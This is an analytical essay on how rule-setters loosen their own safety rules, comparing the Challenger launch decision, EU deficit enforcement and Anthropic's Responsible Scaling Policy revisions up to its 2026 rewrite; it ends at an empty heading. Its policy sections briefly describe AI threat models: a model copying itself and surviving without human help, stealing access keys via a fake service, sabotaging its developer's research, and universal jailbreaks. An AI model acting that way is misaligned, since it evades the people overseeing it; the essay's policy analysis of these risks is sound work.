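The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had kept flying with a joint they knew had problems.

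NASA required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission safely after one failure. In 1982 managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted that the backup ring in a booster joint might not seal once rising pressure had bent the joint. The joint therefore no longer met the requirement. NASA waived the requirement for the joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told investigators that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied any connection.

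The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. When it did, the engineers began working out how much damage was safe.

| Date | What the engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The next flight review did not consider the damage |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test, so NASA accepted the risk |
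| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in substance, and flights continued |
| June 1985 | A primary ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July |
| July 1985 to January 1986 | Seal problems appeared on five of the next six flights | The booster manager waived the constraint every time |

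A launch constraint was a formal bar on flying. By Marshall's definition, it applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed the constraint and also had the authority to waive it. He told the Presidential Commission that he understood the constraint to require each flight review to check whether the latest damage was within past experience. On that interpretation, flights could continue indefinitely without a repair.

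Mulloy did have a technical reason. He and his colleagues concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start, and that putty in the joint had hidden the fault during a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch. They raised the pressure to 200, expecting this to expose a bad seal. But higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, which was meant to keep hot gas away from the rings. When NASA had raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100, the share of flights with damage there had risen from 12 to 56 percent. At 200 it reached 88 percent.

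The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, where the ring had failed. Mulloy did not put a similar constraint on the field joints, which connected the segments of the booster, and a field joint later failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the damage model had failed for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other.

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but according to the Presidential Commission, the senior officials who ran the final reviews knew about neither the constraint nor the six waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the chairman asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the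 launch, Marshall's system recorded the problem as closed, so Challenger flew without a recorded waiver. Mulloy called the closure an error.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F. One Marshall official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready, but Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that this time the company had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work.

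The flight history would have helped them. The field joints had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. The managers looked only at the flights with damage, which concealed the pattern. The Presidential Commission noted with surprise that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion.

### Vaughan's account and its critics

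The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan also suspected recklessness when she began studying the case in search of an example of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she changed her mind. She checked three of the most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's written procedures, found that the managers had followed the procedures, and concluded that the accident was "mistake, not misconduct".

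Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. The engineers would find a sign of danger, and the managers would formally acknowledge it, review the evidence and formally accept the risk. The shuttle would then fly and come back. Each review started from what the last one had accepted and approved only a small step beyond it, so nobody had to decide to lower the standard. In 1981 any damage to a ring was a surprise, but by 1984 damage of up to 0.090 inches was expected, and in 1985 the managers had an explanation even for a ring that failed completely.

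In her account, a waiver was an official procedure with paperwork and signatures, and the people who used it thought they were following the rules. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used and therefore how they made decisions.

Other accounts are harder on the managers. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Allan McDonald represented Thiokol at the launch site and opposed the launch. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that his memoir describes untruthful behaviour by some NASA and Thiokol staff. The behaviour Aerossurance mentions came after the accident, so it need not conflict with Vaughan's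 explanation of the earlier decisions.

The failure to report the launch constraint fits Vaughan's account less well, because the Commission found that it broke a written requirement. Not everyone had come to regard the damage as normal, either. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, but he later said that he had not told the right people. Vaughan is probably right about how the standard shifted, but some of the people closest to the problem noticed the shift and could not get anyone to act.

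In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam damaged a wing. The investigators again described a flawed organisation, which suggests that the problem was more than a few careless managers in 1986. Their findings don't independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she took part in the investigation.

The dispute affects which safeguard would help. A penalty may deter a manager who knows he is cutting corners, but it will not deter one who has completed the waiver procedure and believes the evidence supports him. In his case, someone outside the project needs to compare each new finding with the original standard, so that the last exception does not become the new baseline.

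### European budget limits

Countries that share the euro have a reason to limit one another's borrowing, since a debt crisis in one can spread to the rest. The Stability and Growth Pact, which Germany pressed for in the 1990s, was supposed to keep each government's annual deficit within 3 percent of national income and its debt within 60 percent. Governments are most tempted to exceed the limits when growth is weak, because tax revenue falls just when voters want more support.

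The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the limits and recommends action, but the Council, made up of national ministers, decides. As *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* recounts, the Commission recorded an excessive deficit in Germany in January 2003 and in France that May. By November it wanted the Council to give both countries formal notice, the last stage before sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and several of the remaining ministers could expect to need leniency for their own countries later.

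On 25 November 2003 the Commission's proposal failed to win a majority, and the ministers instead passed a weaker resolution, described in Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France*. They welcomed the two governments' promises to bring their deficits below 3 percent in 2005 and suspended the procedure while they waited for results. They had an economic argument, since both countries were growing slowly and larger cuts might have made matters worse, but the pact did not provide for such a suspension.

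The Commission took the Council to court and won in part. In July 2004 the judges annulled the suspension but ruled inadmissible the complaint that the Council had failed to give notice, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004). Agence Europe (2004) explained in *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* that the Council could not set aside the treaty's rules, or rules it had imposed on itself, and follow an "alternative procedure". If the ministers failed to agree on enforcement, however, there was no decision for the court to annul.

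The ruling therefore did little to make enforcement more likely. King (2004) observed in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that it appeared to leave the Council free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research centre, told VOA that the Council still had the last word on fines but could no longer use any procedure it liked. *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision* (Barthelemy, 2004) reported that the Commission's president said the decision confirmed the pact's role, while Germany praised its flexibility.

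In 2005 the governments changed the rules through the proper procedure, keeping the limits of 3 and 60 percent but widening the exceptions. Under the original pact, a government could normally claim the exception for a severe downturn only if its economy had shrunk by at least 2 percent in a year. After the reform, any fall in annual output or a long period of very slow growth could qualify. Governments could also get more time to correct a deficit. The reform clearly loosened the rules, but the governments had to publish and defend it. Growth then improved, the French and German deficits fell below 3 percent, and the Council closed both cases in 2007 without fining either country. We can't tell how much the pact contributed to the lower deficits.

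In the pandemic, the governments used an exception they had written in advance. In 2011 they had added a general escape clause for a severe downturn across the euro area or the whole EU. The Commission proposed using it in March 2020, and the ministers agreed within days. The clause let governments depart temporarily from the normal budget requirements, provided that they did not endanger their finances in the medium term, and it left the pact's procedures in place. Unlike the exception that ministers had improvised in 2003 for two powerful countries already in breach, it applied to every member, and they used it for an emergency that everyone could see.

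The governments had a good reason to activate the clause in 2020, but its lack of a fixed end date was a weakness. They extended it several times for separate reasons, later citing the war in Ukraine, and it remained active until the end of 2023.

### When a company writes and judges its own rule

An AI developer could copy trial registration fairly directly by publishing, before it tests a model, which tests it will run and what scores would count as crossing a threshold. That would make it harder to decide afterwards that an awkward test was unsound, or that a more reassuring one had been the important test. The COMPare results suggest that the developer should also pay somebody to compare the plan with the final report, and agree beforehand to publish any corrections.

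The analogy is weaker on consequences, because a capability threshold may stop a company from selling its main product, whereas a registered outcome restricts what researchers can claim. The company therefore has more reason to look for a way around the rule. It would also be harder to find out whether the rule worked, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and the tests keep changing, while Kaplan and Irvin had 55 broadly similar trials to compare.

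Of these cases, the shuttle program's decision-making most closely resembles an AI company's. Mulloy imposed the constraint, interpreted it and waived it, much as a company's executives can write a threshold, decide what the test results mean and accept the remaining risk. He never amended the rule, so the drift came from how rules and evidence were interpreted, which is a less visible way to make an exception. A developer would repeat NASA's reasoning if it released a model it could not quite clear, saw no disaster, and treated that as a reason to clear the next one more easily. It could guard against this by recording, for every exception, how far the model was from the original standard.

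NASA had better evidence than an AI developer is likely to have, because it usually recovered the boosters and could measure the damage. A developer may never learn that somebody nearly succeeded in using its model to build a weapon, so it can infer even less from a series of uneventful releases than NASA could from a series of safe landings. But an AI threshold can become outdated much faster than a standard for a rocket joint, so returning to the original threshold will sometimes be a mistake.

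The European case is discouraging for voluntary frameworks. The pact had a separate monitor, decision-maker and court, and two large countries still avoided the penalties. A developer may have nobody outside the company in any of these roles. Laws such as California's could serve a role like the court's, but the 2004 ruling suggests they would mainly force a company to change its rules openly before departing from them.

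The 2020 clause would be hard for AI developers to copy. No government caused the pandemic to escape its budget limits, and anyone could see that it was happening. A rival's launch is the event most likely to tempt an AI developer to invoke an escape clause, but the developer may have helped provoke the launch and can only partly assess its dangers from outside. A clause for that situation would need a trigger that outsiders could verify and an end date that the developer could not extend on its own.

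## Anthropic's pause commitment and its first revisions, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between September 2023 and May 2025. The promise to pause stayed in the policy until Anthropic removed it in 2026. But the promise's effect depends on the rules for when a pause is due, and Anthropic changed those rules considerably.

### What version 1.0 promised

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models before it could meet the safety rules for them. Anthropic told the British government that this was perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic would stop training if security measures were missing, because a thief could copy a dangerous model as soon as it existed, but would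 only delay the release if deployment measures were missing.

To stop in time, Anthropic had to identify a dangerous model before it finished training. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level it considered dangerous. A model that just missed triggering one test could have four times the effective compute by the next, but it should still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below that level. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, because better prompting and software tools can make a model more capable without a larger training run.

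If a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the result. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write a new test, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

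Version 1.0 defined ASL-2, which covered the models of the time, and ASL-3. Anthropic thought any definition of ASL-4 would soon be out of date, and compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised instead to define ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests for them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Without this promise, the company could have reached ASL-3 with no higher threshold in its policy to which the commitment to pause would apply.

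Anthropic expected the ASL-3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also warned that the testing rules, like the rest of the policy, "can and likely will be amended over time". Readers could therefore cite the same document to argue that the promise was firm or that it was provisional.

### When a rival scales on anyway

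A developer that promises to pause has to decide what to do if others don't. Version 1.0 was strict about this in ordinary competition. Anthropic would measure the danger of its models against what people could do without advanced AI, and would not count other companies' language models in that baseline. Anthropic explained in the policy that another company's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

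An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced it with a clause about rivals. Both provisions differ from the escape clause METR proposed in September 2023.

| | What would justify going on | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Rivals' scaling poses unacceptable risks, and the developer has exhausted other ways of preventing them | Tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe |
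| Version 1.0, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help in the defence | Consult governments, and present the case publicly as far as possible |
| Version 2.0, 2024 | Another developer has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to, and this poses a serious risk for the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate |

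Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to relax its rules in a very rare kind of emergency, to help avert a catastrophe. Under version 2.0, it might relax them if a less careful company caught up, which could happen in normal competition. The justification would instead be that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger was small.

That argument is reasonable when a dangerous model without safeguards is already on the market, since an attacker needs only one such model. It is much weaker when the rival is only "on track to imminently pass" the threshold. Two developers approaching the same threshold could each cite the other's progress to justify lowering safeguards before either had released anything dangerous. Outsiders would struggle to dispute either claim, because the evidence would be a forecast about a competitor's unreleased model.

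In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a critique published when version 2.0 came out, Zach Stein-Perlman accepted the idea behind the clause but thought it muddled two situations. A company might lower its safeguards while staying behind the leaders, or it might lower them to win the race because it trusted itself more than its competitors. He argued that it matters that the company adds little risk only in the first situation. A company trying to win might have to take large risks, and would need to argue that they were smaller than the risks of letting somebody else win.

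Stein-Perlman also wanted a much franker disclosure, such as an estimate of how many deaths a year the company expected to cause. Anthropic would only have had to acknowledge a level of risk for the whole industry. That is far less embarrassing than the admission in METR's proposal, so it is a weaker deterrent.

The clause loosened the policy by widening the conditions under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards. It can also be read as candid, since the company could always have amended the policy when a rival pulled ahead, and it was arguably more honest to name the most likely reason in advance. But Anthropic put the clause in a footnote and left it out of both its announcement and the changelog's list of the most notable changes. By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a separate appendix on the subject.

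### October 2024: the late test

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reported four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

One set of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said its staff had used the time to bring out more of the model's abilities, which improved the results. Version 2.0 then doubled the interval to six months. According to Anthropic, the three-month rule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

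This change loosened the rule, since a five-month gap would have broken the old version but was acceptable under the new one. It may also have been a sensible correction of a mistake in the old rule. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being, though he expected it to become too long as models got closer to being dangerous. Still, missing a deadline by three days does not by itself justify extending it by three months. If staff needed more time for each round of testing, Anthropic could have set a deadline for starting it and allowed longer to finish.

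The new wording was also less definite. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months of improvements had accumulated, and run a full set of tests if they had. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company checking every two months could check at five and a half months, find that no tests were due, and not check again until seven and a half. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the revision, replied that the policy did require a full assessment at least every six months. Another commenter agreed that Anthropic surely intended this but disputed that the text said so.

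The three other shortfalls received less attention, although two of them bear more directly on whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model:

- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold safety margin, because Anthropic did not know how to predict the margin with confidence.
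- Staff had replaced the example tasks for measuring autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguity in the text might have required.

Anthropic began tracking the gaps left by the missing techniques. In the other three cases it changed the policy, lengthening the interval, dropping the fixed sixfold margin, and no longer naming particular tests in advance. We would expect this pattern whether the rules had been badly drafted or had become inconvenient. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

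### October 2024: the autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint

Under version 1.0, a model triggered ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to measure this ability to copy itself and survive with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

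This threshold is less precise than it looks. Anthropic listed only five tasks, which is too few to measure a pass rate well, and described them as placeholders. A model that could pass exactly half of all such tasks would have a 50 percent chance of passing two or fewer of any five, and so would appear to be below the threshold half the time. Counting one success in ten tries as a pass makes the test more cautious, which partly offsets the problem.

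Version 2.0 changed the trigger to a "checkpoint", so a model that could do a wide range of these tasks would no longer automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic would instead run further tests and "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by then. It explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and that it now believed abilities at that level did not require ASL-3.

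The same revision added a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up progress, so that two years of progress took one. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, by multiplying a 4.2-fold growth in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. The second condition therefore meant growth of about 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

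That is a high bar. Stein-Perlman calculated that meeting it would require all other progress to run at about 2.7 times its usual speed if computing power kept growing at its usual rate. He also noted that by the time a company had observed a thousandfold gain over the past year, progress would already be faster than that.

One critic commenting on Anthropic's announcement called the change a serious downgrade. The critic argued that a model able to automate AI research might already be catastrophic, so the company had replaced an early warning with something close to the disaster itself. Version 1.0, however, had mentioned automated AI research only in its speculations about ASL-4 and contained no firm commitment about it. Version 2.0 therefore dropped one automatic trigger and added a new one.

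Removing the old trigger loosened the policy, and it also corrected a mistake if the tasks were a poor guide to danger. That is plausible, since Anthropic had presented them from the start as placeholders that would almost certainly change. But outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic reported its change of mind in the changelog without giving the evidence behind it.

### What else changed in October 2024

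Some parts of version 2.0 were stricter. Version 1.0 required stronger safeguards when a test triggered, while version 2.0 required the company to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic later placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of this rule. The new version also gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, barred the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and committed it to an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year.

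The safeguards became less specific. Version 1.0 required that world-class experts fail to get catastrophic help from an ASL-3 model after trying for many dozens of hours on each subject. It also required the company to keep the model's prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 described the result the safeguards had to achieve and left the method open. Stein-Perlman first criticised the vagueness of the security rules, then changed his mind after another commenter's objection. He concluded that nobody yet knew which protections would work best, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste effort. He added that a strong version of the looser approach would need outside auditors.

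The changelog describes a few changes too mildly. Under a heading about having "clarified" its security rules, Anthropic reported that ASL-2 no longer included a commitment to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on the original's outputs. Its stated reason was that models at this level were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter. That may be a good reason, but removing the commitment still loosened the rules.

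Anthropic also failed to keep one promise that it did not list among its shortfalls. In version 1.0, it said it would publish a fuller list of its security measures after RAND, a research institute, released a report on protecting model weights. The report came out in May 2024, but in October a commenter on Stein-Perlman's critique noted that Anthropic had still not published the list.

### March 2025: the next safety level

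Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dropped the promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. In the changelog for version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into groups that need the same level of safeguards. A model might need stronger safeguards for biology than for AI research, so promising to define a whole level at once would add "unnecessary complexity".

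The two promises differ partly in timing. Anthropic originally had to stop training if it had not yet defined the next level. Under the new promise, it would update its thresholds "in parallel with" the stronger safeguards, so unfinished definitions would no longer delay training in the same way.

Version 2.0 had already made the old rule, a plain promise to define ASL-4 before training began, less clear. One passage required a check against the ASL-4 thresholds before Anthropic deployed an ASL-3 model. Another made the check a condition for both deploying and training models above the ASL-3 threshold. Neither passage repeated the promise, and the October changelog did not mention the change.

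In Anthropic's favour, version 2.1 did much of what the promise was meant to achieve. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also gave dramatic acceleration of AI research its own threshold, separate from the one for automating junior researchers' work. Anthropic expected both of these higher thresholds to require at least ASL-4 security, and it committed to describing the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. These changes were in place several weeks before Anthropic first used ASL-3.

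On that reading, Anthropic did the required work and then removed an awkward rule. Critics can reply that it had promised tests as well as definitions, that version 2.1 left the content of the ASL-4 safeguards for a later update, and that the company was no longer obliged to define ASL-5 in time. The change loosened the policy, though probably with little immediate effect. It would have been easy to miss, because Anthropic's page of policy updates describes version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" its thresholds and mentions the new commitment to reconsider them without saying that it replaced an older one.

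### May 2025: which insiders count

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect a model's weights from most thieves, including terrorists, criminal groups and the company's own employees. Until May 2025, it covered theft by all employees except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees with considerable skill and support who were working for a foreign government.

On 14 May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, state-backed or not, from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. It defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, but it no longer covered the people best placed to steal the weights.

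Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. In any case, only a few employees could steal the weights. For AI research, it worried that the model itself would sabotage the company's work, which could happen without theft.

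The argument about numbers is weaker if a thief publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable computers could then run the model and train away its refusals. The changelog does not discuss this possibility. Version 1.0 had taken theft more seriously. It described a "significant risk of catastrophe" if a malicious actor stole and used an ASL-3 model, and gave this as the main reason for the security rules. Anthropic may still have been right to change its view, since few people with access would want to leak a model and a jailbreak needs no inside help.

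Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. The change was a loosening, because it clearly permits something that the old text did not. Whether it was also a convenient exception is a separate question.

The timing suggests that it was. Anthropic had revised the policy six weeks earlier and left this footnote alone, and the stated reason for changing it does not depend on anything that happened in between. The old wording had no practical effect while ASL-3 was a future standard, but now somebody had to certify that Anthropic met it. If the company could not meet the security standard or find an equally good interim measure, its policy required it to delete the weights of its new flagship model.

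The timing could also have an innocent explanation. People often discover that a rule is too broad when they first have to apply it, and a security team working through the standard may well have found that it required protection nobody had meant to promise. Defending against skilled employees who need access to do their jobs is very hard, and may have been out of proportion to the danger from Opus 4. We don't know whether Anthropic would have met the standard without the change, and knowing that would do the most to settle the matter.

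Even if the innocent explanation is true, Anthropic handled the change badly. It could have activated ASL-3, reported that it did not yet meet the requirement on insiders, and explained why it thought the risk was acceptable. That would have left the original standard in place to measure against. Changing the standard first allowed it to announce full compliance, much as Marshall could list the shuttle's seal problem as closed in its tracking system.

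### How firm was the promise?

People had been arguing about how much the policy promised since it first appeared. In October 2023 Hubinger, who had helped draft it, published the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. Campaigners were then asking for an immediate halt to training stronger models. Hubinger objected that they had not said what would end such a pause, whereas a scaling policy set out what a developer had to show before continuing. He hoped governments would eventually make such policies compulsory.

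Siméon Campos, who founded the French organisation SaferAI, replied the same month in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He compared the policies with established practice in other industries and found important parts missing, especially a stated limit on the risk the company would accept. He also thought the name was misleading because it implied that scaling could continue responsibly. He suggested calling the policies voluntary safety commitments.

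Hubinger and Campos were partly addressing different questions. Hubinger defended a structure in which a test result triggers a pause and a set of safeguards ends it. Campos asked whether its wording was definite enough to make anyone pause.

The argument resumed after the October 2024 revision, when a SaferAI researcher said that version 2.0 was both weaker and vaguer. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer and that the autonomy threshold had risen a lot, but not that the biology threshold or the ASL-3 security standard had become much weaker. He also objected that version 2.0 failed what he called the LeCun test, because so much depended on the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy. A policy passes this test if it would still keep people safe with someone like Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that the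 technology is so dangerous, in charge of applying it.

Anthropic's critics also overstated their case at times. Stein-Perlman accused the company of quietly treating its ASL-3 autonomy threshold as only a warning line, then withdrew the charge after Hubinger and another commenter went back to the original wording. The critic of the autonomy change claimed that Anthropic used to fix its tests in advance and now let its chief executive decide whether a model was dangerous. The critic retracted both points after another reader answered that version 1.0 had not fully specified its tests either, and that under version 2.0 the executives could only accept or reject a case that staff had already made.

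After the retractions, the critic still complained that version 2.0 openly relied on judgement, whereas version 1.0 had at least aimed for conditions that anyone could check, such as a 50 percent pass rate. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been relying on judgement all along, and was disappointed that it had become the official method.

When Anthropic announced version 2.0, it wrote that it was keeping its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That was accurate, and it gave people who wanted to rely on the promise reason to be reassured. But the revision also lengthened the interval between tests, dropped an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and widened the circumstances in which a rival's behaviour might excuse the company. Those changes made the commitment less likely to require a pause, although the new AI research threshold and the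 duty to show that a model was below each threshold made a pause more likely.

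## Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that contains no general promise to pause. The company had kept that promise through three revisions, while changing many of the rules for when it applied. Anthropic used to describe the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research institute GovAI, that the new version omits this language.

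Anthropic gave up a promise about future models that would need protections it did not yet have and doubted it could build alone. It did not remove any safeguard it was already using.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It will argue for the industry-wide recommendations and try to set an example, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

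| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly help expert teams to make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend the ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist states |
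| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Publish its assessment of the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the model will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test the model's behaviour | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the model itself |

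In the first row, the two columns are nearly the same because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. In the last row, Anthropic recommends that certain results be achieved, but its own plans only describe activities. For example, a developer could finish an ambitious research project on security and still have model weights that a foreign government could steal.

The plans come partly from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's list of public but non-binding goals. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. On 2 April Anthropic reported meeting its first two goals, launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changing the way it retains data could improve its safeguards. Neither goal was likely to delay a product, so we can't infer much from them about how the company will treat a goal that does.

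Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone else has access to it. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, compare those safeguards with its recommendations for the industry, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

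The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from management, must also approve it if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to a danger other developers have already created.

Version 3.0 required outside review only if two conditions were both met. The model had to be "highly capable", meaning it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and Anthropic had to have redacted so much that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer would publish an opinion but could not block a release, and the policy did not require Anthropic to wait for the opinion before deciding.

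Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the late trigger for external review. He argued that few organisations without ties to Anthropic or its staff have the expertise to do such a review, and that the company would struggle to rebut an unfair one publicly without revealing secrets. He also thought a firm future requirement would push Anthropic to practise now, and the company was already running trial reviews. Until the trigger applied, though, Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose what to redact, which Williams and Freund call grading its own homework.

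### Three promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept two promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors, along with a weaker promise to copy good ideas.

The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Test scores for public models would not provide that evidence, because a rival might have a much better model that it hasn't released. Anthropic would need reliable information about its rivals' unreleased models and training plans, which they have good reason to hide. The duty is also harder to trigger than to end, since it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

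The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or is about to have them, can make strong arguments for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can. One secretive or careless company among these competitors is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Suppose there are four such competitors, all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. Its chance of getting strong evidence about all four is only 41 percent (0.8⁴).

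The third promise has the trigger that is easiest to meet. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. A published description and some independent testing might be enough to show that the trigger has been met. But Anthropic does not promise to delay anything in this case, and it estimates the cost itself.

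None of these promises requires a delay when several developers are close together and at least one is cutting corners, which is the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. The company concedes that it will often know too little to tell which scenario it is in. Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of intentions that would not solve the coordination problem. He opposed a stricter version, in which Anthropic would pause unless it could show that its rivals were careless, because the company might then have to carry out a very expensive pause that nobody thought was useful.

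### The company's three reasons

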